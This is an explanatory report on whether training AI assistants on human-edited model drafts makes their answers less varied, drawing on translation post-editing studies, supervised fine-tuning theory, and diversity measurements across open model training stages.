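# Does Training on Edited Model Drafts Harm AI Assistants?

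## Editing model drafts, and how it narrows the written answers

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start from a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). To turn it into an assistant, they pay people to produce example answers, among other things. People can write these answers from scratch, but often they correct a draft written by a model, which is usually faster and tends to give a fuller answer. The corrected answers also tend to resemble one another, so anyone who buys or builds training data has a practical reason to ask whether that makes the assistant worse.

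### How an assistant gets its training

Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it may well respond to a question with more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts, and train the model to predict their text. At each token, training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token the demonstrator used more probable. So if a habit appears in thousands of demonstrations, training strengthens it thousands of times, whether or not anyone meant to teach it.

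In preference training, people or other models compare answers to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the answers they judged better. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train directly on the comparisons. Others first train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would choose, and then train the assistant to earn high scores from it. In reinforcement learning (RL), as this report uses the term, the model samples its own answers and receives a reward for good ones, often from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers vary the order of these stages and repeat some of them, but demonstrations enter early, so later training can strengthen or erase what they taught.

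### What an editor does to a draft

In model-seeded editing, a person produces a demonstration by correcting or rewriting a model's draft. A demonstration counts as written from scratch if its author saw no model draft. Two public datasets document the editing workflow in some detail.

*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) took prompts from No Robots, a collection of human-written demonstrations, and had ten open models draft the responses, one model per prompt. Twenty-five experienced editors then revised the drafts. For each one, an editor judged whether it answered the prompt, checked facts where necessary, removed errors and made-up content, improved the style and proofread the result. Two lead editors validated every submission. The guidelines recommended changing between 20% and 40% of a response.

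The editors changed far more than that, about 70% on average. They reported that the recommended range was hard to keep to because rewriting a whole passage often worked better than patching it. Even at high edit ratios, the core content of the response stayed the same, so an editor can evidently replace most of the words in an answer and still keep the model's plan and main points. The lengths also hint that the drafts influenced the edited answers. Answers written from scratch to these prompts for No Robots averaged 153 tokens, the model drafts 216 and the edited drafts 184, so editing closed only about half of the gap.

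Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, had one group write feedback and another edit the drafts. Three to five annotators each wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback on a draft. They could use the internet but not language models. The team kept the three annotators whose judgments agreed most and passed their feedback to the editors, who revised the draft. This produced 14,461 edited responses. The edits preserve most of the draft's initial tokens, and when Wang and colleagues used the data to train a model that edits other models' answers, it returned the draft unchanged around 30% of the time after SFT alone. They suspected that copying was an easy way to predict most of the tokens correctly, and they added a round of RL to stop it.

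Both teams also discarded drafts that needed no changes and drafts so poor that the editor would have had to start over. In the second case, a person's own answer would have replaced the model's. In Wang and colleagues' early rounds, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The team classed these as bad edits, had tasks reworked, and used the bad versions to train the reward model to give such edits lower scores. This is sensible quality control, but it also removes the personal choices that would have made the edited answers differ from one another.

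Both projects used drafts from many models, which works against this narrowing. Beemo's drafts came from ten models and HelpSteer3's from more than a dozen, so the editors did not all start from the same voice. A company that generates every draft with its own latest model does not have this protection.

### What counts as variety

Researchers use "diversity" to mean at least three different things. Lexical diversity is variety in wording, often measured by the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number. Semantic diversity is variety in meaning. To estimate it, some researchers convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and measure the distances between them. Others extract the key points of each text and count how many are distinct. Functional diversity is the extent to which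 answers to one prompt differ in ways a user would find meaningful for that task. For example, a user can benefit from four different remedies for a dull opening paragraph, but if four answers give different boiling points for water, at least three of them are wrong.

These quantities don't always change together. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which instruction tuning (essentially SFT on prompts and answers) increased lexical diversity but constrained the diversity of syntax and meaning. Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of meaning. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model revise its own short stories twice. The average embedding distance between stories grew slightly, but this mostly reflected new wording, since paraphrase made up 44% of the changes and the plots hardly changed.

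The simplest way to measure functional diversity is to count. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts such as "Name a computer scientist" and tallies the distinct valid names that come back. A plain tally treats a name that turns up once like one that turns up a hundred times, however. Entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread, corrects for this. If answers of kind *i* make up a share pᵢ of the total, the entropy is

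H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and e raised to the power H gives the effective number of answers: the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy.

Suppose a company collects one demonstration for each of 1,000 different prompts, all from people who have fallen out with a friend. Each answer recommends one of four things: talking it over, writing a letter, waiting, or asking somebody to mediate. If each piece of advice appears 250 times, the entropy is ln 4, about 1.39, and the effective number is 4. Now suppose the drafting model usually recommends talking it over and the editors rarely change that, so that 85% of the answers recommend it and 5% recommend each alternative. The entropy drops to about 0.59 and the effective number to about 1.8. All four kinds of advice still appear, but the chance that two answers picked at random give the same advice has risen from 25% to about 73%.

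In this example, every prompt has exactly one answer, before and after. Most SFT datasets are like this, including Beemo, which has 2,187 prompts and 2,187 edited answers, so there is no variety within a prompt to lose. The narrowing appears across prompts, when answers to many different questions share the same structure, stance or stock example.

The effective number also depends on how we sort the answers. Sorting by exact wording counts all 1,000 as different in both cases. A low number isn't necessarily a fault, since talking it over may be the right advice for 85% of these friends. We can't call the narrowing a loss without knowing something about what the prompts called for.

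### Evidence that a draft narrows the text

Translators have edited machine drafts, a practice called post-editing, for much longer than AI annotators have, and research on their work provides the most careful evidence on wording. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) compared post-edited translations with translations from scratch in three datasets, two of news and one of subtitles, covering English, German, French, Spanish and Chinese. It used four measures: type-token ratio; lexical density, which is the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs among all words; how far a translation's length departs from the source sentence's; and how far its sequence of word classes departs from what is usual in the source language. The ranges below cover six pairings of dataset and language direction.

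| Measure, relative to translation from scratch | Post-edited text | Raw machine output |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 1.2% to 4.8% lower | 2.9% to 10.9% lower |
| Lexical density | 0.5% to 4.3% lower | 0.7% to 5.1% lower |
| Difference in length from the source | 38.5% lower to 6.7% higher | 9.1% to 38.5% lower |
| Distance from source-language word order | 2.0% to 13.8% lower | 3.1% to 33.7% lower |

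Post-edited text has a more varied vocabulary than raw machine output but a less varied one than human translation in all six pairings, and the difference from human translation is statistically significant in five. Toral suggests that editors restore some of the variety but not all of it, because the draft primes them. The effects are small, though, and the datasets have flaws. Volunteers, who were not necessarily professionals, translated the subtitles from scratch, while professionals did the post-editing. In one of the news sets, the human translators worked from a Czech original rather than the text the machines received. Toral also cites a 2017 study by Daems and colleagues in which neither translation students nor a trained classifier could tell post-edited text from human translation.

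*DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) contains a clear example of the priming. In the study, 18 professional translators worked on the same English documents, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from a machine draft. One sentence was "Inland waterways can be a good theme to base a holiday around." The Italian translator who worked from scratch described the waterways as an excellent starting point for organising a holiday. The machine draft had *un buon tema*, "a good theme", followed by an awkward verb, and the post-editor fixed the verb but kept *un buon tema*. The edited sentence is correct, and many other editors might have arrived at it. Post-editing was also consistently faster in this study, and that speed is much of its commercial appeal.

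It is unclear how far this carries over to people who edit an assistant's answers. Translators have little freedom over content, so translation can show convergence in phrasing but hardly any in stance or choice of example. Toral also measured variety within a body of text. He left for future work the more relevant question of whether several people's edits of one draft resemble each other more than versions they wrote independently.

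Padmakumar and He (2023) addressed that question more directly in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* They hired 38 people to write argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. Each person wrote alone, with GPT-3 (a base model), and with InstructGPT (a version trained further on human feedback). With either model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. They collected ten essays per topic in each of the three conditions, 300 in all.

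The writers used both models about equally. They accepted roughly 70% of the suggestions they requested, and the models supplied about a third of each essay's characters. Only InstructGPT significantly reduced diversity. Textual overlap between the key points of essays on the same topic, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.154 for solo writers, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. At one setting of the clustering procedure, 94% of the key points were distinct in solo essays, 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT.

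The software logged every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could trace the repetition to the text InstructGPT supplied. The passages writers typed themselves were as varied as ever. InstructGPT's five suggestions also resembled each other more than GPT-3's did. So the narrowing seems to depend on which model writes the drafts, and a company that started its drafts with a base model might see much less of it. But writing done with GPT-3 scored as slightly less varied than solo writing on each of these measures, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a slight effect.

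These writers received short continuations and wrote two thirds of the essay themselves, whereas an annotator today receives a complete answer and decides what to take out. The keystroke data suggest that the similarity between essays comes from the model text that writers keep. If so, editing a full draft should produce more of it. An experiment in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. Its essay writers used a current assistant, GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, which offered brief feedback but no draft. The average similarity of ideas between essays rose only from 0.735 to 0.748, and it did not measurably rise when writers had two assistants in different roles.

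The closest test of editing whole drafts is the story experiment by Li and colleagues. In one condition, a model planned, wrote and reviewed a story and a person revised it, twice over. The experiment measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories written for the same prompt. The final stories scored 0.40. Stories that only people had worked on scored 0.53 and stories that only the model had worked on scored 0.19, apparently averaged over successive versions. The revisers thus recovered more than half of the variety missing from the model's stories. They were told to make the story as creative as possible, and they dropped and transformed whole plot elements. An annotator told to correct errors and otherwise leave a good answer alone would probably recover less.

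In the same experiment, diversity also fell when people revised stories that other people had written, by 0.11 over two rounds. In one chain, the prompt was about an AI, but one draft described a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned the scene into the AI's first stream of consciousness, which readers rated as both more creative and closer to the prompt. Editing brings drafts that stray from the assignment back to it, whoever wrote them. Part of the sameness of edited drafts may therefore come from the editing rather than the model, and a fair test would need human drafts that other people had edited.

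Anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first option one sees, affects judgments as well as phrasing. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Without help, a majority of the five people who read an excerpt chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they could see the suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%. The share that all five chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%. One theme, people basing vaccine decisions on data, appeared 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the aided ones. The suggestions did not make the workers faster. Labeling differs from editing prose, and the task was deliberately ambiguous, but deciding whether a draft's stance is acceptable is a similar kind of judgment.

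Experts also leave many drafts unchanged. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons to answer patients' questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4o. The surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. One said he edited "only where there was strong disagreement". He would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he kept a draft that said one week because it was not completely wrong. The surgeons also said that the answers were becoming alike. Some disliked this, while others pointed out that a hospital wants every doctor to give the same follow-up date. The study did not measure the similarity, so its only evidence for it is what the surgeons said.

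Drafts can also make a writer take a more neutral position. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 100 people that found nearly 70% more neutral essays on whether money leads to happiness among those who relied heavily on a model. But participants chose how heavily to rely on it, and people without a firm view may have relied on it more, which weakens the comparison.

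None of these experiments had paid annotators write demonstrations with and without drafts from a current model, and it is not clear whether such a test would find more or less narrowing. Editors have less reason to change better drafts, which suggests more narrowing than the older studies found. But annotators who write from scratch for a company often follow a style guide and answer to a reviewer, so their work is presumably less varied than free essays or stories, leaving less variety for drafts to remove. Some annotators may also not be writing from scratch. Li and colleagues discarded 40 of the 467 stories they collected because contributors had used AI, pasted in text or apparently copied from a common source, or because the story built on such a contribution.

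### From narrower answers to a worse assistant

The worry about edited drafts rests on three claims. The first is that editing makes the demonstrations more alike than they would be if people had written them from scratch. The second is that training on these more uniform demonstrations makes the assistant's answers vary less. The third is that this loss of variety makes the assistant worse at some task.

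Each link can fail. Editing may not narrow the data much if the drafts come from many models or from a base model, or if editors are free to discard a draft. Narrower data may not narrow the model if later training would have removed the variety anyway, or if the few demonstrations that differ are enough for the model to keep giving other answers. In the example of the quarrelling friends, 150 of the 1,000 answers still recommend something other than talking. A narrower model is worse only at tasks where someone needs the answers it no longer gives. The studies above support the first link, more firmly for wording than for substance, but do not test the other two.

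## Whether narrower demonstrations make a narrower model

In theory, SFT gives a model the same spread of answers as its demonstrations, so narrower demonstrations should make a narrower model. Real training follows this theory only loosely. The same demonstrations can produce models that differ in how varied their answers are, and some of the sameness in a model's answers seems to come from pretraining or from the stages after SFT.

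### What SFT should do in principle

SFT searches for the parameters that make the demonstrations as probable as possible, a method that statisticians call maximum likelihood. At each position in an answer, training minimizes the cross-entropy

L = −Σ q(y) ln p(y)

where the sum runs over every possible next token y, p(y) is the probability the model gives that token, and q(y) is the share of the data in which it comes next. L equals the entropy of the data plus a measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when p and q are identical. Training can't change the entropy of the data, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. Rare answers count too. If an answer appears in the data and the model gives it almost no probability, −ln p(y) becomes very large.

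Of the 1,000 demonstrations about quarrelling friends, 85% recommend talking it over, and 5% each recommend a letter, waiting or a mediator. If a model can't tell the prompts apart, its loss is lowest when it gives the four kinds of advice in exactly those proportions. The narrower data do produce a narrower model, but it still gives the rare advice as often as the demonstrations do.

A real model can tell the prompts apart, though, and each prompt has only one demonstration. For a single example, q is 1 for the token the demonstrator used and 0 for every other token (a "one-hot" distribution). The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) is p(y) − q(y). Each training step therefore raises the score of the demonstrator's token and lowers the others, stopping only when that token's probability reaches 1. A model that memorizes all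 1,000 answers and becomes certain of each gets a lower loss than one that reproduces the proportions. The formula doesn't determine how the memorizing model will answer new prompts.

Sampling can narrow the output further. Developers often sample at a temperature T below 1, which means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so that likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less so. Many also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the fewest most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose a single token determines which of the four kinds of advice the model gives. At a temperature of 0.6, the share of answers that recommend talking rises from 85% to 97%. If top-p is then set to 0.95, only the token for talking is kept, and the other three kinds of advice never appear. Four equally common kinds would remain equally common under both settings.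 Sampling can therefore turn a moderate narrowing in the data into a complete one in the answers users see, even if the model has learned the proportions perfectly.

### Why training may narrow a model further

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model. They compared answers to the same prompt using Self-BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much the answers share words and phrases. On short instructions, one Mistral model's score rose from 12.7 to 44.5 after fine-tuning. Variety fell in eleven of the twelve comparisons across six models and two sets of prompts. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on short stories. Its developers had already trained it well beyond the base stage, and it kept trying to reason step by step. A model judge rated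 the answers higher after fine-tuning in all twelve comparisons.

According to the researchers, a model trained on a small dataset loses variety because it learns the dominant patterns and neglects the rare ones, and because it forgets some of the range it acquired in pretraining. To test this, they kept the demonstrations the same and changed the loss function. Focal loss multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model already gives the correct token and γ is a positive constant, so training concentrates on the tokens the model still predicts badly. GEM, a method from *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), is meant to limit forgetting. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that it amounts to fitting a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities to the data, which lets the model itself stay less certain.

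With the Mistral model and the short instructions, Self-BLEU was 44.5 with the ordinary loss, 29.3 with focal loss, 27.7 with GEM and 21.2 with the last two combined. Quality stayed between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 5. The demonstrations were identical in all four cases, so the ordinary loss must cause much of the sameness. Neglect and forgetting may not be the explanation, because focal loss and GEM also make the model less certain in general, which would add variety whatever the cause.

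A general reward for uncertainty doesn't seem to be enough. In *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an entropy bonus during SFT made the model less certain of its tokens but did not raise the chance that at least one of 32 attempts at a problem was correct. A demonstration shows one good answer but not which others would be good, so rewarding uncertainty adds bad options along with useful ones. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) therefore encourages variety selectively, depending on how much room for choice there is at each token.

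### Two sets of demonstrations for one model

Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, offers more direct evidence on the choice of demonstrations. Its developers released the training data and a checkpoint from each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines 13 of these checkpoints, all with about 7 billion parameters. One is the base model. Six belong to two lineages, Think and Instruct, which both went through SFT, DPO and RL. The other six, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL.

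Think's SFT demonstrations were about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's were about 2.2 million answers without the reasoning, from a broader set of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

Karouzos and colleagues gave the models 15 tasks, most with 500 prompts, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They stripped out Think's reasoning and measured semantic diversity as the average embedding distance between the 16 final answers. SFT on the two teachers' answers removed 62% of the base model's diversity. After SFT on the broader sources, the loss was 38%. Averaging their results by type of task shows where the gap comes from:

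| Tasks | Loss after SFT, two teachers (Think) | Loss after SFT, broader sources (Instruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization (3 tasks) | 68% | 27% |
| Code (3) | 68% | 48% |
| Math (3) | 58% | 19% |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite misconceptions (1) | 66% | 8% |
| Following instructions (2) | 51% | 49% |
| Story writing (1) | 56% | 49% |
| Contested topics and varied user requests (2) | 64% | 63% |
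| All 15 | 62% | 38% |

Almost the whole gap comes from the first ten tasks, where the question or the source text constrains the answer. On the other five, which leave the content fairly open, the average losses were 57% and 55%. So the broader sources made hardly any difference on the tasks where users probably value variety most.

Some of the gap also reflects Instruct's weaker answers. After SFT, Instruct solved 73% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school math questions, while Think solved 92%, and wrong answers can vary more than right ones. On one set of news stories, a model judge preferred Instruct's summary to the reference summary only 20% of the time, against 97% for Think. But errors don't explain the whole gap, since the average distance among correct GSM8K answers alone was 0.098 for Instruct and 0.060 for Think.

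The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of broader data. The developers began Instruct's SFT from the Think model after its own SFT, so Instruct had already learned from the two teachers. Training on the broader data then restored a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. This suggests that further training can partly reverse such a loss, and Instruct might have kept more diversity if it had started from the base model. The datasets also differ in content, not only in number of sources, since only Think's includes reasoning and only Instruct's is described as including function calls.

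The study involved no human editing either. Two models wrote 2.3 million answers, and they are surely a more uniform source than a team of annotators who correct drafts, check facts and rewrite whole passages. The 62% figure is therefore probably too high for edited drafts.

Later training mostly evened out the difference. DPO reduced diversity by another 23 percentage points in Instruct but only 4 in Think, which had already lost most of its diversity. RL then lowered Instruct's diversity by 5 more points and raised Think's by 4. The finished models retained 34% and 38% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data affects when and how sharply a model narrows, but not how narrow it ends up.

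This result comes from one base model and one pair of lineages, which isn't enough to establish a general rule. If it holds more widely, a company that paid people to write every demonstration from scratch would lose most of the added variety during preference training.

The model's outputs narrowed in meaning but not in wording. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

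Turning off Think's reasoning restored little of the variety on most tasks, so reasoning before answering was not what made the answers alike. Summaries were an exception. On the same news stories, the distance between the finished model's summaries rose from 0.09 to 0.22, but the judge preferred them to the reference 50% of the time, down from 98%.

### Removed errors and lost alternatives

If a model used to make five different mistakes and now makes none, its answers have become less varied, but the loss is harmless. To distinguish this from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If a model loses variety only by eliminating errors, its correct answers should stay as diverse as before.

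On GSM8K, the average distance between all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the finished Think model. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050. So Think had stopped making a range of mistakes, but its correct solutions had also become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues give these shares of the lost diversity as narrowing among correct answers, with the rest due to removed errors:

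| Task | Share due to narrowing among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval, instructions with checkable constraints | 83% |
| Three math tasks | 57% to 64% |
| MBPP, short programming problems | 38% |
| HumanEval, short programming problems | less than 10% |

These shares are approximate at best. Dividing one drop by the other in the study's results gives about 65% for MBPP, not 38%. The base model also solved few HumanEval problems, which left few correct answers to compare. But the contrast between IFEval and HumanEval is large however one calculates it.

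A pupil who wants one correct solution to a math problem doesn't need the model's other solutions to look different. Variety is useful when someone samples many answers and combines them, as in majority voting, where the most common of 16 final answers becomes the model's answer. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%.

Think had much less room to improve, and its single answers were still more accurate than the base model's voted answers. A fairer comparison uses two models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, Think with its reasoning turned off and an RL-Zero model trained on math each got about 49% right on a single attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think. This fits the idea that narrowing reduces the value of repeated sampling.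 But voting works because correct attempts share the same final result while wrong ones differ, so variety among the mistakes may explain part of the gain.

Repeated attempts at HumanEval suggest the same thing. Think wrote a working program on 87.7% of single attempts, compared with 81.2% for Instruct. But with 16 attempts per problem, Instruct found at least one working program for 98.2% of the problems, compared with 95.7% for Think.

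On TruthfulQA, voting lowered accuracy in every model, because the most common answer was often the misconception that the question was meant to draw out. The drop was 1.4 points for the base model and 1.7 for the finished Think model, so the base model's more varied answers hardly protected it. This comparison doesn't support the interpretation of Karouzos and colleagues, who take the lower accuracy as evidence that a loss of diversity amplifies errors.

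Another TruthfulQA result is more concerning. Given 16 attempts at each question, the base model answered 28.5% of the questions correctly at least once, compared with 19.3% for Think and 19.6% for Instruct. Accuracy on a single attempt fell much less, from 10.0% to 8.6% for Think and 8.1% for Instruct. On this task, training seems to have removed some correct answers that the base model could find.

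Stories and contested questions have no agreed correct answers, so for these the study could only compare variety with a judge's preferences. On story prompts, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in both finished models. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons. Training clearly improved the individual stories, but a judge who reads two stories at a time cannot notice how similar a model's stories are across many samples.

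PRISM is a collection of prompts from people in many countries, with a focus on values and controversial subjects. Both finished models lost about 78% of the base model's diversity on these prompts, and the effective number of answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6. The judge preferred the finished models' answers to the base model's 94% of the time for Think and 91% for Instruct.

The two lineages differed on an extra test of whether answers contradict one another. Think's answers to a PRISM prompt still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's answers reflected different points of view or were just inconsistent.

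### Favorites from pretraining

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that demonstrations contribute less to a model's narrowness than people assume. On this view, a model already favors certain answers after pretraining, and SFT reveals and strengthens those preferences.

The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 demonstrations from LIMA, a small general-purpose dataset, plus 30 metaphors of the form "X is a Y". The 30 metaphors taught the format but left out the five topics tested later (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and any images that might influence the answers on them. The researchers then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. For four of the five topics, one image was clearly the most common, while the metaphors for hope varied the most. The model tended to call time a river, for instance, and nostalgia a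 photograph. Across the five topics, the most common image averaged 39% of the answers. None of the fine-tuning examples contained these pairings, so they must have come from pretraining.

Next, the researchers added a single demonstration for each topic, in reply to the exact prompt used in the test. When the demonstration contained the model's most common image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When it contained the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt implausible images from the world of food, such as "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", after a single demonstration. It adopted the sandwich image only after the researchers had repeated the example five to seven times.

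Base models repeated similar metaphors even without fine-tuning. When the prompt opened with a cheerful offer of help, as an assistant's reply might, Llama 3.1 called time a river in 87% of its completions. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 called it a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. A plain prompt for a metaphor produced more varied answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT data can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it.

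That conclusion seems too strong. Seven copies of an example make up less than 1% of a dataset of about 1,000 examples, but a drafting model's habits could appear in a much larger share of edited answers. The experiments cover one kind of task, one base model and a small dataset, and Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test broad shifts in the data.

The results also suggest that an unusual demonstration can make a model's answers more varied even if the model never copies it. In a version of the experiment that updated all the model's parameters, 79% of the model's metaphors for nostalgia compared it to a photograph. After one demonstration that compared nostalgia to a cupcake, this fell to 32%, though no answer mentioned a cupcake. The share of the most common metaphor also fell on the other four topics, by 4 to 18 percentage points.

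Examples in a prompt had a similar effect. When the prompt contained three well-known metaphors, a base model described time as a river or a thief in 99% of cases. With three less conventional metaphors, it did so in 29% of cases and used 26 other images in the rest. These are small experiments, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

If the results do generalize, they suggest that model drafts supply the kind of answer that SFT amplifies most easily. This is an inference, because Fortier and colleagues had Claude write all the added metaphors and did not compare drafts with human work. A model asked for a metaphor about time often produces a river. An editor has no reason to take it out, and the next model picks it up from a single example. People who write from scratch sometimes choose a river too, but some of them choose an image that no model favors. The next model is unlikely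 to adopt any one of those images, but together they might keep the river from dominating.

The effect would presumably be strongest when the drafting model and the model in training have the same favorites, which is likely if a company drafts with its own previous model. Using another company's model may help less than hoped, because different model families share some favorites. All three base models, for example, most often compared doubt to a shadow.

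However, writing demonstrations from scratch probably wouldn't get rid of the favorites. They emerged from 30 examples of the format alone, and any set of demonstrations has to teach a format. In the metaphor experiments, one demonstration with the favorite image raised that image's average share from 39% to 69%, while one with an implausible image lowered it only to 32%. Demonstrations written from scratch might therefore avoid the increase and even weaken the favorite.

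### Which stage narrows the model most

Researchers disagree about which stage of training removes the most variety. Liu (2026) blames preference training in *The Alignment Tax*, a study mainly about detecting wrong answers. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from the base model Mistral-7B, from a version after SFT, and from Zephyr, the version after DPO. Liu grouped two answers together if enough of their pairs of adjacent characters matched. All ten answers fell into one group for 0% of questions with the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

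That is zero, three and eight questions, so the case against DPO depends on a difference of five. The average number of groups per question, which is calculated from all the answers, fell by nearly equal steps, from 9.28 to 8.63 at SFT and then to 8.01 at DPO. In Tülu 3, another open model family, it fell from 9.46 to 9.02 at SFT and recovered to 9.31 after DPO and RL. A separate measurement gives Liu more support. In the Zephyr line, the average entropy of the next token fell from 1.175 to 1.055 at SFT and then to 0.776 at DPO, so the second fall was more than twice as large as the first.

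Fortier and colleagues found convergence earlier in training, after SFT. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from two sizes of Tülu 3 and two of Olmo 3. The average embedding similarity, where 1 means identical in direction, was already between 0.71 and 0.81 after SFT and rose to between 0.80 and 0.84 after DPO. The prompts with the most uniform answers after SFT mostly still had the most uniform answers after later stages.

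Fortier and colleagues did not include the base models in this comparison, so it can't show how much of the similarity SFT had created. The later rise in similarity is also larger than it looks, because the remaining distance between answers shrank by about a third at DPO for both sizes of Tülu 3. On the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, Liu found slightly more variety after preference training, while Fortier and colleagues found considerably less.

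The choice of measure could explain much of this. Suppose SFT reduces the answers to a question from four kinds to two, and DPO then reduces them to one. If we count only the questions with a single kind of answer, DPO appears to cause all the loss of variety, although SFT removed two kinds of answer and DPO only one.

Character overlap is also a poor measure of meaning, as the Olmo 3 stories show, and it depends heavily on length. When Liu let one model write up to 200 tokens instead of 40, the share of questions whose answers all formed a single group fell from 32% to 8%. Preference training often makes answers longer, which could make them look more varied on this measure than they are. The prompts also differed, and questions about misconceptions leave less room for variety than open-ended requests do.

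The data and the training recipe matter too. In Olmo 3, DPO removed 4 points of diversity after SFT on two teachers' answers and 23 points after SFT on broader sources, so how much diversity a later stage removes depends on how much the earlier stage left. Zephyr and Tülu 3 used different preference data, and Tülu 3 added an RL stage.

Liu observed the largest narrowing in Qwen3-14B. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions in the base model and 28.5% in the finished assistant. Qwen3-14B's developers have not released a version saved after SFT but before preference training, so outsiders can't tell which stage was responsible.

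The order of the stages may also make SFT look worse than it is. A base model rambles, misunderstands requests and makes varied mistakes, all of which count as diversity. The first training stage removes much of this, whichever stage it is. Because SFT usually comes first, a comparison with the base model counts the lost errors against SFT, along with any good answers that disappeared. The RL-Zero models, which skipped SFT and DPO, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model.

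The effect of edited drafts on the finished assistant therefore depends on the training after SFT. Olmo 3's later training removed most of the variety that the broader demonstrations had preserved, so users of a model trained that way might hardly notice whether annotators had edited drafts or written from scratch. If preference training keeps most of the variety, as Liu found for Tülu 3, more of the drafting model's habits would presumably reach the user.

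## Why edited drafts can train a better model

Much of the variety that editing removes is useless, such as differences in whether annotators put the answer first or last. Demonstrations may be easier to learn from when they resemble one another and what the model would have written anyway. In several experiments, small models solved more problems after training on model-written or lightly edited answers than after training on human-written ones.

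### Less to fit and less to change

Suppose half the annotators open with the answer and half with the reasoning, and nothing in the prompt predicts which. Unless the model memorizes individual examples, its loss on that choice can't fall below ln 2 (about 0.69), the entropy of a coin toss. If every demonstration opens with the reasoning, this part of the loss can fall to zero, and more of the training goes into the content. But useful variation, such as four different remedies for a quarrel, also raises the lowest loss the model can reach.

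The other argument is about familiarity, which is how probable an answer already is under the model to be trained. Researchers usually measure it by perplexity, where a low value means a familiar text. For an answer of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability the model gives the t-th token after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens at each step.

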